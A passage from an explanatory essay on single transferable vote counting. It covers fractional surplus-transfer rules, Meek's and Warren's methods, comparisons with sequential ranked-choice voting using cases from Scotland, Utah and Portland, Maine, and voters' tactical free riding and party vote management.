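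The weighted inclusive Gregory method fixes this by scaling each ballot down from the value it had on arrival. Officials divide the surplus by the winner's votes, instead of by the number of ballots, and multiply each ballot's current value by the result. B has 34 votes and a surplus of 8, so the multiplier is 8/34, or 0.235. A ballot that reached B at full value moves on at 0.235, and one that came from A at 0.52 moves on at 0.52 × 0.235, or 0.122. No ballot can gain value, because the multiplier is always below 1.

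The three fractional rules treat B's 60 ballots like this:

| | 34 from A | 20 from A through C | 2 from C | 4 B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on arrival | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves, last parcel only | 0 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0 |
| Leaves, unweighted | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Leaves, weighted | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

The bottom three rows each add up to 8 votes, but they can lead to different winners. Suppose 48 of the 54 ballots from A's supporters rank E fourth, while the other 6 and the 6 full-value ballots rank D fourth. Under the unweighted rule, E gains 6.4 votes and wins the last seat by 24.4 to 23.6. Under the weighted rule, E gains 5.86 votes and D wins by 24.14 to 23.86.

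If only the last parcel moves, the result depends on which ballots happened to pass through C. If all 20 of A's ballots in that parcel rank E, then E gains 7.3 votes and wins. If those 20 include the 6 that rank D, E gains 5.1 and loses.

The weighted rule is the easiest of the three to defend. Every ballot contributed to B's victory, and each gets back the same proportion of what it contributed. Jacobs, Johnson and Buckland (2026) add in *Counting Votes with Multisets* that both random selection and last-parcel transfers can make the outcome depend on luck or on the order in which officials handle the ballots. The rules can differ widely. In Farrell and McAllister's example, a parcel of 25,000 full-value ballots lifts a candidate over the quota. Those ballots transfer with a combined value of 20,000 votes if only the last parcel counts, 3,125 under the unweighted rule and about 7,140 under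 the weighted one.

When the Proportional Representation Society pressed for the weighted rule in 1986, the parliamentary committee decided it was too cumbersome. Officials would have had to sort each winner's ballots by value and keep the groups apart for the rest of the count, which is a lot of work with millions of paper ballots but trivial for a computer. Electoral officials also argued that a rise in a ballot's value would very rarely affect a result.

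Western Australia has since changed its rule. After the 2001 dispute, a minority of a parliamentary committee wanted to adopt the last-parcel rule. *The case of the surplus votes*, in Business News, reports that Narelle Miragliotta compared five methods and found that they differ in both the value they assign and the ballots they move. The state's upper house now uses a close relative of the weighted rule, according to Jacobs and colleagues. Scottish councils use the weighted rule.

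### Ballots with no next choice

So far, every ballot has listed another candidate who could receive the vote. In real elections, many voters rank only one or two candidates, and officials need to decide whether part of the surplus should leave the count with those ballots.

One approach is to divide the surplus by the winner's whole total, even if some ballots have no next choice. If the winner has x votes and a surplus of s, every ballot gets a transfer value of s/x, and those with no next choice exhaust at that value. The other approach is to keep the ballots with no next choice in the winner's quota and spread the whole surplus over the rest. If z votes have no next choice, the transfer value is s/(x − z). Morton gives this as the rule in Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory. If the ballots that can move are worth no more than the surplus, they all move at full value.

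The choice of formula can change who wins a seat. Suppose 34 of A's 54 supporters mark only A, and the other 20 rank B and then C. Dividing the surplus by the whole total gives 28/54, so the 20 ballots carry 10.4 votes and the other 17.6 votes of the surplus are exhausted. B rises from 4 votes to 14.4, and then to 16.4 when C is eliminated. E has 18, so B is eliminated and the majority wins one seat. Under the Tasmanian formula, the 20 ballots are worth less than the surplus of 28, so they move at full value. B rises to 24, gets C's 2 votes, and wins with exactly 26.

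Both formulas have a reasonable case. Under s/x, all 54 of A's supporters contribute equally to A's seat, at 0.48 of a vote each. Under the Tasmanian formula, the 34 who marked only A fill the whole quota, and the 20 ballots that ranked B move at full value. The 34 lose nothing, because they ranked no one else their votes could help, and B gains 9.6 of the 17.6 votes that would have exhausted under s/x. The other 8 are lost under either formula. For a count meant to prevent waste, the Tasmanian formula seems better.

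Cambridge does much the same with whole ballots. Its officials skip any ballot that names nobody still in the race and leave it with the winner.

Some surpluses cannot be transferred under either formula. *Advances in STV Margin Computation* (2026) includes a count in which a candidate wins with 350 votes against a quota of 308. The transfer value would be 42/350, or 0.12, but none of the ballots has a next choice, so no candidate receives the 42 surplus votes.

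The losses under s/x can be large even in an ordinary election. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Heitzmann, 2026) describes the 2012 count in Almond and Earn, a three-seat ward of Perth and Kinross in Scotland. Alan Livingstone won immediately with 1,112 votes, 189 above the quota of 923. Only about 123 of those 189 votes reached another candidate. The other 66 exhausted because some 389 of Livingstone's supporters had ranked nobody else. Under the Tasmanian formula, each of the other 723 ballots would have carried 0.26 of a vote instead of 0.17, and all 189 votes would have moved.

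### Meek's method

Under every rule described so far, once a winner's surplus has moved, later ballots skip that winner and the transfer value never changes. The result therefore depends on when each candidate wins, and the same Scottish ward shows how much.

Henry Anderson, of the Scottish National Party, reached the quota in the third round with 923.37 votes, a surplus of 0.37, so each of Anderson's ballots transferred at almost no value. When Andrew Dundas was eliminated soon afterwards, ballots worth 39.5 votes named Anderson next but not Anderson's party colleague, Wilma Lumsden. Anderson already had a seat, so these votes skipped Anderson and exhausted. Lumsden then lost to Alan Jack by 14 votes.

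If Anderson had fallen just short of the quota in the third round, Dundas's 39.5 votes would have gone to Anderson, creating a much larger surplus, much of which would have gone to Lumsden. According to Heitzmann, a single voter who ranked Anderson first and Lumsden second could have caused this by not voting, and Lumsden would have won.

B. L. Meek proposed a way round the problem in 1969. Winners go on receiving ballots, and each winner has a keep value, the fraction of every incoming vote that the winner holds on to. Candidates who have not yet won keep everything they receive, and eliminated candidates keep nothing. If A's keep value is 0.4 and B's is 0.5, a ballot that ranks A, B, C gives 0.4 of a vote to A. Half of the remaining 0.6 goes to B, and the last 0.3 goes to C. The count finds the right keep values by trial and correction:

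1. Add up what every candidate keeps from all the ballots.
2. Set the quota by dividing the votes that candidates now hold by one more than the number of seats, without rounding up.
3. For each winner above the quota, multiply the keep value by the quota and divide by the winner's votes.
4. Repeat until the winners' totals match the quota, usually to within a millionth of a vote. Then eliminate the candidate in last place and start again.

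In the three-seat example, the quota starts at 25 because Meek's method allows fractions. Suppose C is eliminated. The 2 ballots that rank C, A, B now go to A instead of skipping to B, so 56 ballots reach A, who keeps 25/56, or 0.446, of each. The other 31 votes go to B, who also has 4 first preferences, for a total of 35.

| Pass | A's keep value | B's keep value | A's votes | B's votes | Exhausted | Quota |
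|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.446 | 1 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.714 | 25.51 | 25 | 9.49 | 22.63 |
| 3 | 0.396 | 0.647 | 22.73 | 24.45 | 12.81 | 21.80 |

B has 35 votes against a quota of 25, so B's keep value falls from 1 to 25/35, or 0.714. Most of B's surplus exhausts, because the 56 voters who ranked A above B have nobody left on their ballots. The 4 who ranked B first have A next, so each sends 0.286 of a vote to A. A keeps 0.446 of each transfer, which adds 0.51 votes in total and puts A above the quota.

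The votes in play have dropped from 100 to 90.51, and the quota has dropped to 22.63. Both winners are now above it, so both keep values must fall again. On the third pass the quota falls to 21.80. D, with 22 votes, is over it and takes the last seat. The winners are the same as in the ordinary count, but D reaches the quota without E being eliminated first.

The method needs a computer because the values depend on one another. Any change in B's keep value alters A's total, which alters A's keep value, which alters B's total, and the quota changes too. The calculation therefore has to be repeated, going through all the ballots each time. The corrections shrink with each pass, and Heitzmann cites a 1987 proof that they can settle on only one set of keep values. But officials with paper ballots could not do this for a city in a reasonable time, and a voter would find the calculation hard to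 check.

In the Scottish ward, Meek's method elects a different third member:

| | Weighted rule, round 5 | Meek's method, final round |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 923 | 833.50 |
| Livingstone | already elected | 833.50 |
| Anderson | already elected | 833.50 |
| Lumsden | 756.43 | 856.94 |
| Jack | 770.62 | 810.07 |

Dundas's 39.5 votes now go to Anderson, who can keep a smaller share of every other ballot and pass more on to Lumsden. The quota also falls by about 89 votes as ballots exhaust, so both winners pass on more votes.

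Heitzmann doesn't claim that Lumsden deserved the seat more than Jack, since the race was close and both had real support. The stronger point in Meek's favour is stability. Under the weighted rule, 0.37 of a vote decided the outcome, whereas under Meek's the closest margin that mattered was about 47 votes. Meek's keep values depend only on which candidates remain, not on the order of earlier wins and eliminations. This stability also makes the result easier to confirm from a sample of the paper ballots, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can check the count by hand.

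The two methods usually elect the same people. Heitzmann calls the Scottish ward an exception but gives no figure for how common such exceptions are. New Zealand adopted Meek's method for its health board elections in the early 2000s and now uses it for some local councils.

Because winners keep receiving ballots, the 2 voters who ranked C, A, B now contribute part of their votes to A's seat, which weakens one incentive for free riding.

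### Warren's method

C. H. E. Warren proposed a variation on Meek's method in 1994. Under Meek's method, a winner keeps the same fraction of whatever value each ballot brings, so a ballot that has already given part of its value to one winner gives less to the next than a ballot that arrives at full value. Under Warren's, a winner takes the same amount from every supporting ballot, or whatever is left on the ballot if that is less.

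The difference shows up in the three-seat example. If the passes in the table above continued, the quota would settle at 20, and the 60 ballots would pay for A and B as follows:

| | Paid to A, Meek | Paid to B, Meek | Paid to A, Warren | Paid to B, Warren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 ballots ranking A above B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 ballots ranking B above A | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

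Under Meek's method, the 4 voters who put B first contribute much more of their votes to B than the other 56 do, and much less to A. Under Warren's, each of the 60 contributes a third of a vote to each winner. Warren's method is simpler to justify if one thinks of a seat as something that its supporters win together.

The drawback is that taking equal amounts from each ballot can use up a ballot sooner. If A takes up to 0.6 of a vote from each ballot and B takes up to 0.7, a ballot ranking A, B, C gives 0.6 to A and the remaining 0.4 to B, which leaves nothing for C. If 0.6 and 0.7 were keep values under Meek's method, B would take 0.7 of the remaining 0.4, and 0.12 of a vote would still reach C. In practice the two methods would settle on different numbers, so C's loss would not always be that large. When Farrell and McAllister wrote in 2003, nobody had adopted Warren's method for public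 elections.

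## Why not pass on all of the winner's ballots at full value?

When a winner has a surplus, every version of STV holds back a quota of votes, as whole ballots or as fractions of ballots. Sequential ranked-choice voting, also called block-preferential voting, holds back no votes. Officials fill the first seat with an ordinary IRV count, then strike the winner's name from every ballot, bring back the eliminated candidates, and run IRV again with all the ballots at full value. They repeat this until every seat is full.

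In the three-seat example, A wins the first seat at once with 54 votes. A's ballots then go to the next name on them, 34 to B and 20 to C, and the count for the second seat looks like this:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 38 | 38 | 60 |
| D | 22 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 22 | 22 | out |
| E | 18 | out | out |

B wins the second seat. With A and B elected, C starts the third count with 60 votes and wins immediately. None of A's votes are wasted any more, but the 60 voters take all three seats and the other 40 elect nobody.

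### What a seat costs

Elimination alone uses up all 54 of A's votes on one seat, sequential ranked-choice voting uses up none of them, and STV uses up one quota. Under STV, the 60 voters use 26 votes to elect A and 26 to elect B, and the 8 they have left can't win a third seat against the other side's 40. The quota marks when a candidate is safe, and it also makes the result proportional because voters use up that many votes for each seat they win.

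In this example, deducting fewer votes per seat would also have saved D. If each seat used up 10 votes, the majority would have 40 left after two seats and would tie with the minority for the third, so any deduction above 10 is enough. But a smaller minority needs a larger deduction. If 74 voters faced 26, it would have to be more than 24. The smallest group that can be sure of one of three seats has just over a quarter of the votes, and it needs a deduction of about 25, which is the quota before rounding.

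If all of the winner's ballots pass on at full value, a solid coalition with more than half the votes wins every seat, provided it has enough candidates, because its ballots keep any other candidate from reaching a majority in each count. The coalition doesn't need to limit its candidates or spread its first preferences, as it would have to under elimination alone. In Santucci's model of 51 voters against 49, the 51 win all three seats. If two of them changed sides, the other side would win all three, whereas under STV only one seat would switch.

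The older block vote, in which each voter marks as many names as there are seats, often produces the same kind of sweep. The League of Women Voters of Maine's *Proportional Ranked Choice Voting Study* (2025) gives the example of Derry, New Hampshire, where Democrats received 45 percent of the votes in 2022 but Republicans won all ten seats. Under the block vote, though, a majority can miss the sweep by running too many candidates. If the 60 voters in the three-seat example spread their 180 votes evenly over six like-minded candidates, each would have 30, and D and E would win two seats with 40 each. Ranked ballots prevent this, because eliminations bring the majority's votes back together before each seat is filled.

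### The Australian Senate

Australia elected its Senate this way from 1919 to 1946. Santucci, citing a study by Reilly and Maley, reports that one party won every seat in 55 of the 60 contests. The five exceptions all came in the system's first decade. Chris Hughes, an adviser at the Ranked Choice Resource Center in the United States, told the Portland Press Herald that Australia changed its system in 1948 because one party was dominating the elections. The Senate has used STV since the 1949 election.

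This is the longest record of the rule in national elections, and it agrees closely with the theory. But it can't show how the method behaves where parties are weak or absent, as they are in many city elections.

### Recounting 1,070 Scottish elections

In *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote* (2023), McCune, Martin and colleagues took the ballots from 1,070 Scottish council elections held under STV, almost all of them for three or four seats, and recounted them by the sequential rule. The winners differed in 485 elections, or 45 percent, and in all but 11 of those, only one winner was different. STV elected members of more parties in 293 elections, and the sequential rule did so in none.

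With only two seats to fill from the same ballots, STV and the sequential rule elected different winners in 593 elections. STV chose two people from different parties 1,040 times, and the sequential rule did so 607 times.

In the Strathtay ward of Perth and Kinross in 2022, two Conservatives, two Scottish National Party (SNP) candidates and one Liberal Democrat stood for three seats. The Conservatives had 34.9 percent of first preferences, and STV elected one candidate from each party. The sequential rule would have elected both SNP candidates and the Liberal Democrat.

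The researchers also found that in Strathtay, 1.3 percent of voters had none of their top three choices elected under STV, compared with 15.3 percent under the sequential rule. The 15.3 percent figure understates how many Conservative voters lost out, because it counts only people who ranked Conservatives and nobody else. The two Conservatives were the only candidates who lost under the sequential rule, so anyone who ranked a third candidate had ranked a winner.

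A party can benefit from the sequential rule without a majority of first preferences. In St Andrews in 2012, three Liberal Democrats together had 29 percent of first preferences, and STV gave the ward's four seats to four different parties. The sequential rule would have given the Liberal Democrats three seats and the Conservatives one. McCune and colleagues suggest that the Liberal Democrats were politically between the Conservatives and the SNP, so they received votes when rivals on either side were eliminated. Once the first Liberal Democrat had won, the next was in the same position. They think a fourth Liberal Democrat might have won the last seat too.

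As with the South Australian government's recounts, the parties and voters had prepared for a different system. Under STV, a party that expects one seat usually runs one or two candidates, which is too few to win every seat in a ward. Under the sequential rule it would have good reason to run a candidate for every seat, so real results would probably be more one-sided than those in the recounts.

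The researchers also simulated elections with 1,001 voters and three to six candidates, running 100,000 for each combination of candidates and seats. The two methods agreed about 80 percent of the time with three candidates and two seats, but less than 40 percent of the time with six candidates and four seats. The simulated voters ranked candidates at random, without party loyalties, so the Scottish ballots are the better guide to real elections. McCune and colleagues also construct a two-seat election in which the two methods elect entirely different pairs. This did not happen in any of the Scottish elections.

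### Utah's city councils

Utah let its cities try ranked ballots from 2019, under a pilot programme that the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 277* set to end on January 1, 2026. Cities that used them to fill several seats at once had to use the sequential rule, according to Santucci. Payson and Vineyard were the first to take part. The programme grew to 23 cities in 2021 and shrank to 12 in 2023, and the state Senate rejected an attempt to end it early (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Utah’s ranked choice voting program will continue through 2025 election*, 2024). Vineyard's council voted to leave in April 2025 (Nielson, *Vineyard City Council says goodbye to ranked-choice voting*, 2025), and the pilot ended on schedule.

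As early as 2020, Santucci and Reilly called the choice of count a mistake that could damage the wider movement for ranked voting, in an article published by the LSE. KUER's *Experts Say Utah’s Ranked-Choice Voting Method For Multi-Seat Races Favors The Majority* (2021) carried the same warning to a local audience. McCune and colleagues found no document showing that the cities knew they were choosing between a majority rule and a proportional one.

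Ballots are available for eight of Utah's multi-seat elections. In three of them, STV would have changed one of the winners. The Genola election, with three candidates for two seats, is small enough to follow by hand. Of 378 voters, 197 put Robison first, 93 put Hughes first and 88 put Lundberg first. Robison won the first seat with a majority. Of Robison's ballots, 96 ranked Lundberg next, 86 ranked Hughes next and 15 ranked nobody else.

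| | First preferences | Second seat, sequential | Second seat, STV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | 93 | 179 | 123.6 |
| Lundberg | 88 | 184 | 122.1 |

Robison's supporters preferred Lundberg to Hughes by 10 votes, and everyone else preferred Hughes by 5. The sequential rule counted all the ballots at full value, so Lundberg won by 5, and the voters who had just elected Robison also decided who would serve with Robison. Under STV, the quota is 127, so each of Robison's ballots would have transferred at 70/197 of a vote, or about 0.36. Lundberg's lead among them would have shrunk to about 3.6 votes, and Hughes would have won.

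In Lehi, where nine candidates stood for two seats, the effect was larger. The sequential rule elected Condo and Hancock, whom about 42 percent of voters had ranked one after the other. STV would have elected Condo and Miles. In the actual result, 20 percent of voters got both of their top two choices and 47 percent got neither. Under STV, those figures would have been 3 and 39 percent.

Eight elections are too few to show how often the choice of counting method mattered in Utah, and the candidates ran without party labels, so it is hard to tell who lost representation.

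### The case for a majority behind every winner

The campaign group Utah RCV promised that ranked voting would produce a "true majority winner". The sequential rule applies that standard to every seat on a council. In the three-seat example, 60 voters prefer C to D and 40 prefer D to C, yet STV gives D the third seat. A supporter of the sequential rule can fairly ask why the less popular of the two should sit on the council.

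McCune and colleagues make this argument precise with the idea of a Condorcet committee, a set of winners, each of whom would beat every loser head to head. In the three-seat example, the committee is A, B and C. Such a committee existed in 1,052 of the 1,070 Scottish elections. The sequential rule elected it in 97 percent of those elections, and STV in 56 percent.

That would be a strong argument if coaches were voting to give prizes to the best three athletes in a league, since nobody would want to give the third prize to a weaker athlete for the sake of variety. McCune and colleagues think the argument may also hold in small towns without parties or deep divisions, where voters may just want the two or three best people. They suspect many of Utah's cities were like this.

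On a divided council the argument is much weaker, because the majority behind A, the majority behind B and the majority behind C are the same 60 people. The League of Women Voters of Maine replies that STV also keeps majority rule, but applies it to the council as a whole. A and B can outvote D whenever they agree, so the 60 voters still get their way, and the other 40 have a member there to argue with the majority. The sequential rule gives the majority a third vote on the council, which it doesn't need in order to win.

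A committee in Northampton, Massachusetts, compared the two methods in 2022 and recommended STV for multi-seat elections.

### Portland, Maine, in 2021

In June 2021 voters in Portland, Maine, elected nine members of a commission to revise the city's charter, four of them citywide. Shepherd (2021), in the Bangor Daily News, called this the state's first use of multi-winner ranked-choice voting, a term that could describe either STV or the sequential rule. The Portland Press Herald's account shows that it was the sequential rule: officials held four separate runoffs and removed each winner's name before the next one, but kept the winner's ballots in the pool.

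Portland did this because its charter required every winner to have more than 50 percent of the vote, a rule written for a single seat. The city had used ranked ballots for mayor since 2011 and extended them to other offices in 2020, but the rule stayed in place. Only one candidate can have a majority in a single count, so the city ran four counts. McCune and colleagues write that the city "stumbled into" the method.

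The last seat went to Pat Washburn, who had about 4 percent of first preferences and had already conceded. Steven DiMillo, a Republican, came second on first preferences with 21 percent but did not win a seat.

*An Annotated pRCV Tabulation*, by the League of Women Voters of Maine, recounts the same ballots by STV. With 8,755 votes for four seats, the quota was 1,752. Nasreen Sheikh-Yousef, with 1,959 first preferences, and DiMillo, with 1,850, would have won at once. Most of Sheikh-Yousef's 207 surplus votes would have gone to Catherine Buxton and Washburn, who had run on the same slate. After five eliminations, including Washburn's, Marpheen Chann would have reached the quota, and Buxton would have beaten Benjamin Grant for the last seat by 1,695 votes to 1,438. The only change from the official result is that DiMillo replaces Washburn.

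The League also worked out who would have won by elimination alone. It sorted the candidates into political groups, and the three counts gave those groups very different numbers of seats:

| | First preferences | Elimination alone | Sequential | STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 40.4% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Centre | 29.4% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conservative | 25.9% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Others | 4.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

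Elimination alone gave the largest group too few seats, and the sequential rule gave it too many. The League favours proportional voting and chose the groups itself, so another analyst might group the candidates differently. But DiMillo's first preferences were above the quota regardless of how the other candidates are grouped.

Press reports were broadly right that a progressive bloc moved from one winner to the next, but the bloc did not have a majority of first preferences. As in St Andrews, it needed lower rankings from voters whose first choices were outside it.

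DiMillo's complaint about losing to someone with a fifth as many votes is weak on its own, because STV can do the same thing. In the three-seat example, B beats E with 4 first preferences against 18. A better argument would have been that more than a fifth of the voters put one candidate first, which is enough to earn one seat in four, and they got none because the other voters used their ballots four times.

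The four runoffs also failed to produce the majority that the charter was supposed to guarantee. The Portland Press Herald (2021) reported a final count of 3,478 for Washburn and 2,276 for DiMillo. Washburn's votes were a majority of the ballots still in the count but came from only about 39 percent of the 8,884 people who voted.

By the League's figures, 54.6 percent of voters saw their first choice elected under the sequential rule, and 71.7 percent would have under STV. (The League's later study guide gives 70.1 percent for STV, but the first preferences of the four STV winners add up to 71.7 percent.) Under the sequential rule, 15.5 percent of voters had none of their top four choices elected, compared with 3 percent under STV. The sequential rule did better on one measure, because 451 people got all four of their top choices, and only 18 would have under STV.

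The new commission soon considered changing the method that had elected it. Its members voted 12 to 0 for a proposal to switch to proportional counting, and later 9 to 2 to include it in their preliminary report (Portland Charter Commission, *Public Meetings & Events*). Washburn, who would have lost under STV, voted for the proposal and argued that it "would better represent the views of all voters" (Ballotpedia, *Portland, Maine, Question 4, Proportional Ranked Choice Voting Amendment (November 2022)*). The city's voters approved the change in November 2022 with 63.6 percent in favour (The West End News, *November 8th, 2022 Municipal Election Results*, 2022).

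## Does moving the surplus end tactical voting?

Under STV, supporters of a very popular candidate don't have to choose between that candidate and an ally. In the three-seat example, under elimination alone, at least 15 of A's 54 voters had to rank B first for the majority to win a second seat. Under STV, the majority wins that seat when all 54 vote honestly, because A's 28 surplus votes transfer to those voters' next choices.

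Under STV, a voter's lower preferences cannot affect their higher ones, so voters have no reason to shorten their lists or move a rival to the bottom to protect a higher choice. In *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, Lieberman and Jones (2026) checked nine ways of electing several people from ranked ballots. Only ordinary STV and Meek's method resisted every tactic that works by adding or reordering lower preferences.

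Under all nine rules, however, a voter can sometimes gain by swapping their true favourite with a lower choice. This was to be expected, since Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates for one seat, a voter can sometimes gain from a dishonest ballot under every rule except dictatorship.

### What it costs to vote for a sure winner

The surplus transfer itself gives some voters a reason to vote tactically. Each ballot that helps elect A leaves 0.48 of a vote with A, so a voter who is sure that A will win anyway might prefer to give the whole vote to somebody else.

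Suppose the 20 voters who rank A, C, B put C first and A second. A then has 34 first preferences and a surplus of only 8:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 26 | 26 |
| C | 22 | 22 | 34 |
| D | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| E | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 12 | out |

B is eliminated with 12 votes, which all move to C, and C takes the seat that B would have won. D beats E for the third seat, as before. The 20 voters get both of their favourites on the council, whereas honest ballots would have given them A and their third choice. The result would have been the same if only 12 of them had voted tactically.

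Their ballots now give C 20 votes instead of 10.4. The 34 voters who still rank A first must supply all 26 votes that A needs, so each uses 0.76 of a vote on A instead of 0.48 and has less left for B.

If those 34 voters notice this, they can do the same for B. Once all 20 of C's supporters have switched, A is eliminated if 16 or more of the 34 put B first. The council would then consist of B, C and D, even though 54 of the 100 voters liked A best.

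The majority keeps its two seats despite these manoeuvres, because proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) guarantees them. Tactical voting here only affects which of the majority's candidates win.

### Hylland's tactic and Woodall's

In *Free Riding and Vote Management under Proportional Representation*, Schulze (2011) names two kinds of free riding after the people who first described them explicitly.

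Hylland wrote in 1992 that voters could gain by not voting for a candidate they consider certain to win, even if that candidate is their first choice. Their ballot then counts in full for the next candidate on their list, whereas it would have lost weight first if they had ranked the favourite at the top.

The 20 voters in the example ranked A lower instead of leaving A out. This has the same effect as long as C stays in the race, and it is safer because their ballots would transfer to A if C were eliminated before A had won.

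Woodall had described a different trick in 1983, which works when ballots skip candidates who already have a seat. A voter ranks a hopeless candidate first and the favourite second. If the favourite wins a seat before the hopeless candidate is eliminated, the whole ballot passes to the voter's next choice. Woodall suggested "the Cambridge University Raving Loony Party candidate" as the first choice, and called the loophole a serious drawback.

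Lieberman and Jones give a small example with eight voters and two seats, so the quota is 3. (The letters here are not theirs.)

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | J, K, M |
| 1 | J, K |
| 3 | J |
| 1 | K |
| 2 | L |

J wins with 5 votes, and each of J's ballots transfers at a value of 0.4. Two of them name K next, so K rises from 1 vote to 1.8 and loses the second seat to L, who has 2. Now suppose one of those two voters ranks M first, then J, then K. J still wins, with 4 votes, and the other voter's ballot gives K 0.25. M is eliminated with 1 vote, and that ballot skips J, who has already won, and goes to K at full value. K then beats L by 2.25 to 2.

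Woodall's tactic is easy to get wrong. Suppose a sixth candidate, X, joins the three-seat example, and some of the 20 voters who prefer A and then C rank X first. If seven or fewer do it, C gains a little but is still eliminated before B. If eight or more do it, C is eliminated before X, so their ballots never reach C. If all 20 do it, X has 20 votes to E's 18 and wins the majority's second seat.

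Hylland's tactic can also backfire, but less badly. If too many voters use it, they elect their second choice instead of their first, whereas too many voters using Woodall's tactic can elect a candidate none of them wanted.

### What Meek's method stops

Meek's method prevents Woodall's tactic because winners still receive ballots after they are elected. When X is eliminated, a ballot ranking X, A, C goes to the winner A before C, and A keeps the same fraction of it as of every other ballot A receives. Ordinary STV doesn't guarantee that a voter who contributes to a lower choice also contributes to every winner ranked above it, but Lieberman and Jones prove that Meek's method does.

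But a winner can take a share only of ballots that reach it. A ballot that leaves A out never does, and a ballot that ranks C above A stays whole with C while C is still in the race. In another of Lieberman and Jones's examples, 31 voters fill two seats by Meek's method:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | J, K |
| 10 | J |
| 9 | K |
| 6 | L |
| 4 | M, L |

J wins at once. Many of J's ballots name nobody else, so part of their value exhausts and the quota settles at 9.69. K falls just short with 9.38. M is eliminated next, and M's votes bring L to 10 and the second seat. If one of the two voters who rank J first and K second reverses the order, J has less to pass on and the quota settles at 10.04. K then has 10.09 and wins before any of M's votes can move to L.

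### Why a proportional count cannot remove the temptation

Schulze argues that Hylland's tactic and vote management are the same problem, seen first by a single voter and then by a party. He gives an example with two seats and 100 voters, all of whom rank everybody:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | J, K, L |
| 35 | J, L, K |
| 25 | K, L, J |
| 30 | L, K, J |

J starts with 45 votes and wins, and most of J's surplus goes to L, who takes the other seat. But if the 10 voters in the top row put K first, J and K have 35 votes each and L has 30, so J and K win.

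No count that satisfies PSC can prevent this. With two seats, PSC requires the election of any candidate whom more than a third of the voters rank first, so once the 10 have switched, J and K must win. A count could avoid rewarding them only by electing J and K from the honest ballots too. But then 4 of the 35 voters who rank J, L, K could put L first, which would give J 41 first preferences and L 34, and PSC would require J and L. Those 4 would gain, because they prefer L to K. J must win in any case, so whichever second winner the count picks, some group can change that choice by voting dishonestly.

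Under Schulze's general condition, a set of candidates, one for each seat, can shut out a rival if voters can divide their votes so that each member gets more than a quota from people who prefer that member to the rival. If they do, PSC requires the whole set to be elected. The most a proportional method can do is guarantee a seat to every candidate whom no set can shut out this way.

Schulze STV does so. It compares sets of winners that differ by one person. To score a set against another, it divides each vote among the members whom the voter prefers to the outsider, the candidate who is only in the other set. It keeps the members' totals as equal as possible, and the lowest total is the set's score. In the example, J and L score 37.5 against K, while J and K score 35 against L, so J and L win. After the 10 switch, J and K still score 35, but J and L fall to 32.5, so the tactic works here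 too, as it must.

The method has drawbacks. It compares every possible council with those that differ by one member, and 20 candidates for nine seats make 167,960 possible councils. Unlike in traditional STV, ranking an extra candidate can hurt one the voter ranked higher. Schulze ran the method on 66 sets of ballots that Tideman had collected, and in 19 of them it chose different winners from traditional STV, so its results would often surprise people used to the ordinary count.

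Tideman's proposal, CPO-STV (Comparison of Pairs of Outcomes by the Single Transferable Vote), mainly addresses a different weakness, the accidents caused by eliminating candidates one at a time. It compares possible sets of winners in pairs. For each pair, it removes the candidates in neither set and transfers their votes, then transfers surpluses only from candidates in both sets and adds up each set's votes. It therefore removes a hopeless candidate X before any surplus moves, so a ballot that ranks X above A still contributes its share to electing A.

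CPO-STV does not stop Hylland's tactic. With the honest ballots in the three-seat example, the set A, B and D beats the set A, C and D by 73.6 votes to 64.4. When the 20 voters put C first, the set A, C and D wins by 74 to 64.

A more recent method tries to stop voters from keeping their full vote by moving a winner down their ballots. Hyman (2025), in *A House Monotone, Coherent, and Droop Proportional Ranked Candidate Voting Method*, fills the seats one at a time and can use part of a ballot's vote on an earlier winner even if the ballot ranks that winner below a candidate still in the race. In his example, 200 voters have already elected C and A and must fill a third seat, and 44 of them rank D first and C second. If no part of those 44 votes is used on C, D beats B by 52 to 51. Under Hyman's count B wins, as proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) requires, because B's 51 first preferences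 are more than a quarter of the 200 votes.

Hyman fairly calls the method "free rider resistant", but it cannot be immune to free riding because it satisfies PSC, so the argument about J, K and L applies to it. Like Schulze's method, it lets lower preferences affect higher ones. Voters would therefore lose an easily understood protection in return for partial protection against a tactic that many of them may never have considered.

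### Vote management in Ireland

STV rewards a party for spreading its first preferences evenly among its candidates, and Irish parties have had longer than most to learn this. Suppose 100 voters fill three seats, so the quota is 26. One party has 45 supporters, of whom 35 rank P1 first and P2 second, and 10 rank P2 first. Another 35 voters rank only Q, and 20 rank only R. P1 and Q win at once. P1's surplus of 9 votes raises P2 to 19, but R takes the last seat with 20. If the party had split its first preferences 23 and 22, neither P1 nor P2 would have reached the quota, but both would have stayed ahead of R and won.

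The even split works because a winner who never reaches the quota uses up fewer votes. In the first count, P1 keeps 26 of the party's 45 votes and leaves P2 with 19. In the second count, P1 and P2 win with 23 and 22. Surplus transfers only move votes above the quota, so they cannot give P2 any of the 26 votes that P1 keeps in the first count.

Meek's method would give the party its second seat without vote management, since the quota falls to about 21.7 as Q's surplus exhausts. But in Schulze's example, dividing the vote still helps even though no ballots exhaust and no candidates are eliminated.

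The effect can be seen in Dublin South-East, a four-seat constituency. In 1987 Fine Gael won one seat there with 32.0 percent of first preferences. Garret FitzGerald, then the party's leader, had 21.1 percent, above the quota of about 20, while Joseph Doyle, a running mate, had 8.7. In 1989 FitzGerald urged many of his supporters to vote for Doyle, expecting to receive transfers from other parties' voters himself. Doyle got 15.9 percent and FitzGerald 11.7. Fine Gael's total fell to 27.7 percent, but it won two seats.

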